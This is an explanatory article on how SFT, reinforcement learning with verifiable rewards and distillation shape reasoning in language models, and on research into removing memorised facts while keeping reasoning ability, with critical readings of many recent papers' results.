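When a student copies traces, the teacher chooses the text. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives ordinary SFT from distillation by showing the student only the tokens the teacher picked, without their probabilities. Every token then counts equally, whether it belongs to a filler phrase or to the step that corrects the solution. RLVR doesn't distinguish between tokens within one attempt either, but over many attempts it favours the habits that lead to accepted answers.

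Imitation and reinforcement learning also teach a model to handle different mistakes. Suppose a teacher's trace for the coach problem leaves out the adults, then corrects the error. A student can learn that correction by copying. But the student might tend to make a different mistake, such as calculating that 148 ÷ 48 is about 3.08 and rounding down to 3. The teacher never does this, so its trace doesn't show how to correct it. In RLVR, the student gets no reward when it rounds down, so it becomes less likely to do it again.

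### Learning to leave a dead end

Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that this difference can be very large in a simple setting. Their model must get through a kind of maze. From a fork, $W$ branches lead to $W$ end points, one of which is the target. Each branch has $K$ stages in a row, and $L$ parallel paths connect the two ends of each stage. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move and isn't given the target's location, so it often reaches a wrong end point and has to return to the fork.

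SFT trains the model on the shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns, so the model learns only to go forwards. On the way back from a dead end, it still moves at random. Each time it has crossed a stage backwards, one path continues the retreat and $L$ parallel paths lead forwards again, so with five parallel paths it keeps retreating only one time in six. Once it turns round, it goes all the way to the dead end again, as it was trained to go forwards.

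In RLVR the model explores on its own and receives a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every move. It learns to go straight back to the fork. The expected number of moves then grows in proportion to $WK$, compared with $WL^K$ after SFT. With $W = 3$ branches, $K = 10$ stages and $L = 5$ parallel paths, that is 30 moves after RLVR and about 29 million after SFT, ignoring constant factors.

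The proof compares RLVR with copying perfect routes, but Wei and Kim also show that SFT on the RLVR model's own routes, dead ends included, teaches a model to backtrack just as efficiently. In this setting, copying works if the examples show how to recover from dead ends. This may partly explain why short, polished solutions harmed Li and colleagues' student while QwQ's long traces helped it. Unlike the model in the proof, real language models can often backtrack a little before any such training, and can use the details of a problem to identify a promising approach.

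### Steps that a base model can already take

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether base models can already carry out the steps that reasoning models use, but fail to use them at the right moments. They built hybrids in which a base model writes the answer while a reasoning model decides what kind of step comes next. The final version of their method, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has three stages:

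1. The reasoning model answers about 12,000 exam questions, which produces some 430,000 sentences of reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, here a small network that must describe each sentence's average activations using at most three items from a short list, sorts the sentences into types. Examples are performing a calculation, splitting up the problem and generating candidate answers.
2. The base model reads the reasoning model's traces. At the places where its own first choice differs from the next token in the trace, Venhoff and colleagues fit a steering vector for each type of step, a direction that makes the trace's token more likely when they add it to the base model's activations. A small extra network sets the strength.
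3. The base model answers new problems while the reasoning model reads along. The reasoning model's activations indicate which type of step it would take next, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model's weights never change.

In one example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. The base model alone gave a wrong answer. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried specific values and found $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$, which gives the correct answer of 17.

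The experiment included four reasoning models trained from a base model only by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), four distilled from DeepSeek R1, and QwQ, which had both kinds of training. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from RLVR but only about 11% of the gain from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already take, while distillation teaches it new ones.

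They also recognise that their vectors may be at fault. A model trained by reinforcement learning still writes much like its base model, while a distilled one has learned to write like R1. A handful of vectors may be enough to bring out a familiar kind of step but not to reproduce a foreign style. In the distilled 14B model, 99% of the steering on MATH500 went to two types, restating the problem and "metacognitive markers", so the vectors there may have captured more of R1's way of talking than of its mathematics. In the 7B model trained by reinforcement learning, the three most common types were all analysis or calculation. (The distilled 32B model doesn't fit this pattern, since its most common type was evaluating expressions.)

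The 11% figure also seems to depend on the method. With the 2025 version of the hybrids, the same four distilled models averaged 34% recovery on MATH500, and the two largest reached 57% and 58%.

Timing accounts for only part of the gain, at least in the case where the 2025 version worked best. On MATH500, the base model solved 63.4% of the problems, QwQ 86.4% and the hybrid of the two 84.4%. A single general vector, which made the base model write more like QwQ throughout, raised its score to 76.8%. When the program also added vectors for randomly chosen types of step, the score was 77.8%. Choosing the right type at the right time therefore added 6.6 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain. The general vector may have mostly changed the base model's style, or it may have made the model work through problems more thoroughly.

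### Effort that no longer matches difficulty

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, which compares reasoning models with their distilled students, is much less favourable to distillation. It tested DeepSeek R1, its predecessor V3, six students distilled from R1, and six chat models matching the students in family and size. The tasks were sums in figures, sums in words, syllogisms, other logic puzzles, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?) and common-sense judgments about causes. Between 24 and 310 people had done each kind of task, and the time they took was the measure of difficulty.

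| | Correlation of trace length with human response time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Chat models, without distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students matched their effort to difficulty less well than the chat models did, but solved more problems. On syllogisms, they averaged 96.4% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the chat models. Distillation had given them something useful besides longer answers. Perhaps a model that always reasons at length wastes effort on easy problems but still does well on hard ones.

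The paper also proposes a "linear inflation law", under which students multiply the length of their old answers by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This can't explain the lower correlation. The paper takes the logarithm of the length before computing correlations, and

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C$$

so multiplying every length $C$ by the same factor adds the same constant everywhere and leaves the correlation unchanged. Effort must have shifted between problems as well. The law comes from averages for six pairs of models, which would hide such shifts.

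The sample is also small in that all six students had the same teacher and one of the logic tasks had only 20 problems. The difference between teacher and students is just significant (p = 0.044). The difference between students and chat models is more significant (p = 0.011), but most of the chat models are related to the students rather than being the exact models that distillation started from. Some of the fall from 0.53 to 0.34 could therefore come from the chat models' own tuning.

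Researchers also disagree about what trace length measures. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models write longer traces on problems that take people longer, and called this a similarity in the cost of thinking. Vankov and colleagues replied in 2026 that a correlation doesn't show that models and people reason alike. Another critic, Yueqing Hu, first author of the *Hán Dān* paper, suggested that traces may be a performance rather than a cost. De Varda and colleagues answered that trace length is linked to accuracy and follows established measures of problem complexity. The *Hán Dān* paper proposes that both sides are right about different models, because length reflects difficulty after reinforcement learning but loses much of that connection after distillation.

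### An experiment that could decide

Both papers credit reinforcement learning with teaching a model when to do what, but they disagree about distillation. Venhoff and colleagues say it adds new steps, while the *Hán Dān* paper says it adds mostly verbosity. They disagree even though all four of Venhoff and colleagues' distilled models are among the six in the *Hán Dān* paper.

Both could be partly right. A student might learn new kinds of reasoning steps but use them at the wrong times. It would then be more accurate, but its effort would be poorly matched to the problems.

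A fair test would train four copies of one base model: the first with RLVR, the second on the first copy's traces, the third on R1's traces, and the fourth on R1's traces reworded in the base model's own style, with every step kept. If steering recovered much more of the gain from the reworded traces than from the originals, the 11% would mostly reflect R1's foreign style. If it recovered little of either gain, the copies had probably learned steps from R1's traces that the base model lacked. The second copy would show whether training on traces loses the match between effort and difficulty even when student and teacher start as the same model.

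A direct test of timing could use the second copy to choose when to apply the steering vectors made from the first. If the hybrid's accuracy fell sharply, that would mean imitation had taught the steps but not when to use them.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) kept a teacher model's answers but replaced its reasoning with traces in the style of the student's own model family. This raised two programming scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points, which suggests that style matters, though it is a small result from single runs.

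### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If RLVR only teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a base model should solve the same problems by luck, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

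An invented example shows why this can differ from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. After RLVR, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and the second never, so its average accuracy rises from 10.5% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

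Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But distillation let student models solve problems that their base models could not, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' interpretation.

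With enough attempts, a model can guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model produced at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programming problems provide a further check, because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

Several later papers accept the pattern but dispute what it implies about reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems the model always fails, which are the ones that matter most here. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each has exactly the average reward, so training on them doesn't change the model. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can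 solve if the training problems come in a suitable order. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves occasionally. RLVR trains the model to favor one approach, and the rarer successful ones disappear. Preventing that loss would preserve existing abilities but would not by itself add new ones.

Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction, so their results don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

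### A few hundred borrowed words

Another way to find out what RLVR adds is to let the trained model choose some of the tokens in a base model's output. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, both models read the text so far. If their first choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice; otherwise it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

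The test was 120 problems from four years of the AIME competition.

| Who chooses the tokens | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same, but using the base model's own first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
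| Base model, with "Wait" forced in by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Borrowing one opening word produced 35% of the gain, presumably because it made the base model work more carefully. Borrowing at all the points of difference produced 90.5% of it.

The trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting the word by a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy. Under another rule, all 282 answers that received at least six extra "Wait"s were wrong. Pausing helps when something needs checking, but it can disrupt a solution that was going well. Here the surface style of reasoning was clearly separate from whatever made the trained model better.

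The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the four per cent that were borrowed came to about 250 per answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words, and some were numbers. The borrowed tokens could therefore have supplied parts of a solution as well as good timing, so the hybrids are stronger evidence that the base model already knew how to proceed.

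The combination also complicates Yue and colleagues' finding. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination 67.5%. So the trained model's choices still helped on problems it tended to miss by itself. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance.

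### Random rewards

Gains from RLVR don't always come from the rewards. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for genuine rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty reward signals, reports that the gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

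The survey gives three competing explanations. The first concerns clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can leave a bias towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in code, which works well on these problems.

The second explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's pretraining data evidently included many of the problems. On a clean set, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation, arguing that the training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

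The third explanation is that the outcome depends on how strong the model is to begin with. Its supporters calculate that clipping has too little influence to produce such an effect, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different points in training, the same answers with the same random rewards. The two versions changed differently, so the effect of the training must have depended partly on what each had already learned.

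Genuine rewards are still useful, since they did better on MATH500 and were the only ones that worked reliably on clean problems. But a higher score after RLVR is weak evidence of new reasoning if the test is older than the model and nobody has tried random rewards for comparison.

### Training on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation combines the two kinds of training. The student writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher model then scores every token of it. For each token $y_t$, the signal is

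$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on the problem and the text so far. Suppose the student has forgotten the adults and continues with "So", which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.1. The signal is −1.8, and training makes "So" less likely there. If the student had written "Wait", with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, the signal would be +2.1. The student gets advice about its own mistakes, and much more of it than a single reward at the end would provide.

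In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model can learn from a teacher that gets the answers wrong. They paired each of two students with two teachers. One teacher was a larger model trained in much the same way as the student, and the other had gone through further reinforcement learning. One training set had 7,000 problems that both teachers solved, and the other had 7,000 that both got wrong. The table shows the average score on six sets of competition problems.

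| Student and teacher | Before | Trained on problems the teachers solved | Trained on problems they got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B; teacher with further reinforcement learning (1.5B) | 25.5% | 29.9% | 31.6% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B; larger teacher (7B) | 25.5% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B; teacher with further reinforcement learning (4B) | 13.0% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B; larger teacher (8B) | 13.0% | 13.2% | 14.2% |

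The teacher's success on the training problems made almost no difference, but its own training made a great deal. This is good evidence that the students learned a general way of working rather than particular solutions. A teacher that can't finish a problem may still recognise a bad step in it. (Each teacher had only one try at each problem, so it could probably have solved some of the "wrong" ones on another.)

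Yang and colleagues then looked at where each model was uncertain. A model spreads its probability over several tokens when a solution could continue in different ways, and puts nearly all of it on one token when the next step is obvious. In the successful runs, the student's pattern of uncertainty came to resemble the teacher's. To test whether this helped cause the improvement, the researchers changed where a teacher was uncertain while keeping its ranking of the tokens. Giving an unsuccessful teacher the pattern of a successful one was enough to improve the student.

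This resembles the timing that Venhoff and colleagues attribute to RLVR, but here a student learned it from a teacher. The trouble with ordinary distillation may therefore be that students train on another model's attempts, rather than that they learn from a teacher. Still, *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) finds that the standard on-policy method passes on only part of what a teacher gained from reinforcement learning.

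A model can also be its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy is given a reference solution and scores the attempts of another copy that isn't. Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, compared methods on Qwen3-8B, which averaged 54.8% on two sets of competition problems. SFT lowered this to 53.6%, reinforcement learning raised it to 57.8% and self-distillation raised it to 60.8%.

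They also had another model rewrite some of the reference traces, replacing phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm" with ones such as "I'm checking" while keeping every step, dead end and correction. Training partly on these rewritten traces, with a matching instruction to reason directly, raised the average by a further 0.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.1 in Qwen3-4B. The test covered only two competitions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

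In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an outside teacher's trace as the reference. A copy of the student that has read the trace provides the scores, so the student never has to imitate the trace. This avoids the problem of a foreign style and works even if the outside model's developers reveal only its text.

### Passing on a strategy without the solution

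A reference solution still contains the numbers and the answer. In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a short description of the strategy, which they extracted from solutions by DeepSeek R1. The description gives the type of problem, the approach and the general steps, but no calculations or answer. For the coach problem, it might read: "This is a capacity problem. Count everyone who needs a seat, divide by the seats in one vehicle and round up."

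For each training problem, the student makes eight attempts without the description and four with it. The first eight go into ordinary reinforcement learning. From the other four, the program picks a correct attempt, preferably one that the student could almost have written unaided. At each token it then compares the student's probabilities with and without the strategy $s$:

$$d_t = \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

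Training reduces this difference by moving the second set of probabilities towards the first, so the student learns to act as if it had read the description. The difference is largest where the strategy affects a decision, such as whether to factorise an equation, and close to zero in routine wording. The method therefore gives more weight to the important tokens without anyone labelling them, which SFT on a trace can't do. The program skips tokens where the difference is extreme, and relies less on the strategy once the student can solve a problem alone.

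The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | Before | SFT on R1's traces | SFT, then reinforcement learning | The same, with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.2% | 22.2% | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.2% | 42.7% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

Strategies added 2.2 to 3.0 points to what reinforcement learning had achieved. They also scored 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than two methods that mix R1's full solutions into reinforcement learning.

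Shi and colleagues' results for two Qwen models don't support their claim that stronger students benefit more. They base the claim on the total gain, which was 9.9 points for the 7B model and 6.7 for the 1.5B model. But most of the 7B model's gain came from reinforcement learning. The strategies themselves added 2.2 points to the 7B model and 3.0 to the 1.5B model.

This method comes closer than the others here to teaching an expert's way of reasoning without the expert's facts. The separation is incomplete because a strategy usually refers to knowledge. For example, the advice to use the quadratic formula contains none of the problem's numbers, but it helps only a student that already knows the formula.

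## Removing stored facts while keeping the ability to reason

Shi and colleagues kept the answers out of their teaching material, but their student models still had everything they had learned in pretraining. A more ambitious idea is to take facts out of the model itself. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, proposed this in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He wants to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems.

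### Why forgetting might help, and why it might not

Karpathy thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives a model knowledge, and it builds general procedures for solving problems. He thinks the knowledge interferes with the procedures. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, while people have to look for general patterns because they can't memorize so easily. Karpathy counts this as an advantage for people. A model that can answer from memory has less need for a general method, and may then do badly on a problem unlike anything on the internet.

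He would rather have a model that looks facts up. He guesses that a billion parameters could be enough for a good cognitive core, compared with about a trillion in the leading models of the time. He thinks much of a large model's size goes into memorising web pages, most of them bad.

One objection to removing facts is that a reasoner often needs them to decide what to do next. A doctor whose patient has joint pain and constant tiredness can look up any disease by name, but will look up iron overload only after remembering that it can cause those symptoms. Karpathy accepts part of this objection. He told Patel that a model needs some stored knowledge, because one that looked everything up could not think in its head. He would therefore keep a basic curriculum and remove only esoteric knowledge. This works only if the model stores esoteric knowledge separately enough from basic knowledge for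 someone to remove it alone.

### Removing what few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a trained model's weights that the model uses for few texts. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Its *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* relates the method to Karpathy's proposal.

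Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly from their trained values. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change ruins the recitation. Averaged over many passages, the curvature in those directions is low, because most of the passages don't depend on them. Suppose that disturbing one part of the weights raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 passages, while disturbing another part raises it by 5 on only one of them. The average rise is 0.1 for the first part and 0.005 for the second. Low curvature over a large body of text is therefore a sign of memorised material.

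To estimate the curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B and rewrote each weight matrix $W$ that they wanted to edit as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Each $v_j$ is a pattern in the matrix's input, each $u_i$ is a pattern in its output, and $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The curvature of a connection is roughly $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern appears in the text on average, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the loss depends on the output pattern. They kept the connections with the highest products, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited only the feed-forward parts of three later layers.

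The edited model reproduced word for word only 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations, both down from 99.9%. A rival method, which trains a model to forget particular passages, did nearly as well on similar passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations. Curvature may not be essential, because an edit that ranked parts of the matrices by size alone gave 3.0% and 17.5%, although it did less well on the quotations in a smaller model.

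| Type of task | Share of the original score that the edited model kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original's word for word until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Goodfire compares this with the way people rely on memorised multiplication tables. The model may instead calculate with precise machinery that it needs for few texts, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

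The logic results may look better than they are. In one of the paper's examples, the edited model correctly answered that "False or not (True) and False" is False, which the original model had got wrong. But the edited model grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True, and neither mistake happened to change the answer. Guessing scores about 50% on a test with only two possible answers, so a model can lose much of its ability and still keep most of its score.

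Among the facts, accuracy fell most on the rare ones. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. This is close to the division Karpathy wanted, except that the model lost some arithmetic ability along with the esoteric facts.

The edited model was still far from a cognitive core, because it kept about three quarters or more of its score on questions answered from memory. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues warn that the memorised text could return with further training.

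### Keeping facts in a database

The facts might be easier to separate if they never entered the weights. Developers of vintage models keep later facts out by training on older texts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) keep the texts and change the training loss instead.

They start by adding database lookups to the training text. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", they insert a query for Napoleon's birth date just before the date, followed by the value that the database returns. The training loss is

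$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and 1 for nearly everything else. The model learns to write the query and then to copy the date into the sentence. It gets no direct practice at producing the date from memory. When someone uses the model, a program answers each query from the database and the model carries on writing.

GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents in this way. A smaller model trained on those documents then marked up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. Zhao and colleagues then trained small models (124 million to 382 million parameters) from scratch, some with the lookups and some without.

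In biographies written by the largest model, a trusted source supported 31.9% of claims with lookups and 14.0% without. Llama 2 7B, about 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. The models with and without lookups did about equally well on five tests of language understanding.

Switching off the database tests how many facts the model still stores in its weights. The lookup model's score for biographies fell to 12.8%, barely below the ordinary model's 14.0%, so this test can't show that lookups kept many facts out of the weights. A test of completing short factual statements is more informative. The ordinary model scored 52.0%, and the lookup model scored 58.1% with its database and 38.5% without it. The lookup model may have guessed some answers from the wording when it had no database, but Zhao and colleagues accept that it still memorises some facts.

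Deleting a fact from such a system is simple. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the data. The model then behaved like one that had never learned those facts, according to a statistical test, and did no worse on the rest. Methods that delete facts by retraining tend to damage related knowledge.

The method only covers facts that consist of a thing, a relation and a value. Knowing that proof by induction suits a certain kind of problem, or that adults need seats on a coach, doesn't fit this form. Such knowledge would stay in the weights, where a reasoner probably needs it. The models were also too small to show whether difficult reasoning would survive.

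### A separate network for memory

The external store can also be a neural network. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, leave a base model unchanged and train a second network to serve as its memory. For each position in a 207-billion-token collection of text, they searched the collection for similar contexts and recorded which tokens came next. The memory network learns to predict those tokens in the same proportions, while also learning ordinary next-token prediction. After training it needs no search. At each step, a program averages the two networks' probabilities:

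$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}(y) + \alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}(y)$$

If the base model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.3, the memory gives it 0.9 and the memory's weight $\alpha$ is 0.4, the combined probability is 0.54. Developers can replace a law memory with a biology memory without retraining the base model.

Wei and colleagues ran 17 tests on Pythia, an older family of base models. The version with 410 million parameters averaged 29.9% alone and 37.3% with a memory of 6.9 billion parameters, about the same as Pythia 12B, which scored 37.2%. But the memory is itself a complete language model. Wei and colleagues started it from Pythia 6.9B, which scores 36.3% alone, so most of the pair's score may come from the memory's general ability rather than from the small model reasoning with stored facts.

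A 1.4B model with a 1.4B memory scored 34.4%, slightly more than a single 2.8B model with the same total number of parameters (33.9%). However, the memory had an advantage because it started from a trained model and learned from similarities that the larger Pythia 6.9B had computed.

The best control replaced the memory with a model of the same size, given ordinary further training on the same text with the same amount of computation. On a biology test, Qwen3 1.7B scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 with the ordinary model attached and 23.2 with the memory. On a law test, the corresponding scores were 26.9, 29.1 and 30.8. The way the memory is trained therefore helps beyond what the extra parameters and text contribute.

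The gains in Pythia were largest on knowledge tests, as one would expect from a memory. When the memory and base model were the same size, scores rose by an average of 2.0 points on the eight knowledge tests and 1.2 points on the seven general ones. Scores on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rose by only 0.2 points. But every Pythia model scored below the 25% that guessing would give on LogiQA, so there was hardly any logical ability to measure, and the small gain is weak evidence that logic doesn't depend on memory.

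### A small model trained on tasks alone

Another way to get a compact reasoner is to train one without broad pretraining. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from random weights on 40 billion unique tokens of instructions and responses. The loss covers only the responses, so this amounts to SFT from scratch. The model also reuses its layers. For each token, a fast module updates the internal state three times and a slow module updates it once, and this cycle runs twice.

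| Model | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Ordinary 1B model, same objective and computation | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 64.5% | 53.0% | 34.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 65.8% | 75.5% | 40.0% |

HRM-Text beats larger models in mathematics after training on about a hundredth as much text or less, but some of those models do better on knowledge. Wang and colleagues see a partial separation of knowledge from reasoning in these results.

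The comparison with Llama, Qwen and Olmo doesn't control for the kind of training data. HRM-Text was trained only on tasks with answers, including several large collections of mathematics problems. The ordinary 1B model, trained on the same kind of data, already matched Olmo 3 7B in school mathematics. Switching to HRM-Text's design added 9.5 points in school mathematics, 7.8 in competition mathematics and 7.6 on MMLU. The design therefore improved knowledge scores almost as much as reasoning scores.

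It is also unclear how few facts HRM-Text stores. Its training data included rewritten Wikipedia articles, and none of its eight tests required it to recall a fact without answer options or a passage to read.

### One fact in several places

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a model often does not keep a fact in one place, which complicates all these methods. They followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, and tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a model that could give the fact in one format should also give it in any other format it had mastered. It did not in 47.9% of the cases they could test.

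Another possible reason, besides separate storage, is that recognising Paris among four options takes less knowledge than producing the name. Facts that a model could only recognise were much less likely to be available in other formats.

Elhelo and colleagues therefore searched several trained models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that were needed to recall a fact in one format but not in others. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the set for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. It cut accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. The search favoured such sets, so the result shows that they exist, but the formats may still share other parts of the network.

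A model could still recall some facts by reasoning in writing after it could no longer give them in a direct answer. Elhelo and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to name the country where a landmark stands. Switching off the set for the format of the question cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. The model seems to have used what it had stored for other formats when it reasoned. When the researchers switched off the most damaging of the other sets, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after written reasoning.

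A fact that seems gone may therefore return when the model writes out its reasoning. Showing that knowledge has been removed from a model requires tests in several formats, with and without written reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared whole types of task in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained probes to read the correct multiple-choice option from a model's activations before the model had written anything. On two sets of science and medical questions, the probes became more accurate through the middle and later layers. On logic and mathematics problems, the probes did little better than always choosing the most common letter in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, they beat that baseline by 18 points on logic and 11 on mathematics, compared with 69 on the science questions. A likely reason is that a model can retrieve a fact while reading the question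 but has to work out a solution step by step. A simple probe could also miss a solution already present in the activations.

Another measure, the proportion of near-zero activations in the lower layers, failed a basic check. It varied between tests, but their ranking changed considerably when every question ended with the same word. The proportion never differed significantly between knowledge and reasoning tasks.

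Asking 16 models to write out their reasoning raised the average reasoning score in 14 of them and the average knowledge score in nine. Only the improvement in reasoning was statistically significant. This is compatible with Elhelo and colleagues' result, since an undamaged model can usually recall a well-known fact directly. Knowledge scores rose more consistently with model size than reasoning scores did. That fits Karpathy's belief that much of a model's size is used for memory, although the larger models may also have been trained differently.

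### Reasoning from given facts and from remembered ones

Reasoning survives best when the prompt contains the facts and rules it needs. One of Merullo and colleagues' tests used an invented language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules the model had to work out from the prompt. Much of the logical reasoning that their edit spared also relied on information in the prompt. A model that has lost many facts could presumably still compare two contracts or find a contradiction in a witness statement, as long as it knew the ordinary meanings of the words.

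The edited OLMo 2 kept only part of its mathematical ability. It could still plan the solution to the sheep problem, and a calculator would have corrected its sum. But its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. The paper doesn't separate arithmetic errors from forgotten theorems or badly chosen methods, so a calculator might not reverse the whole loss.

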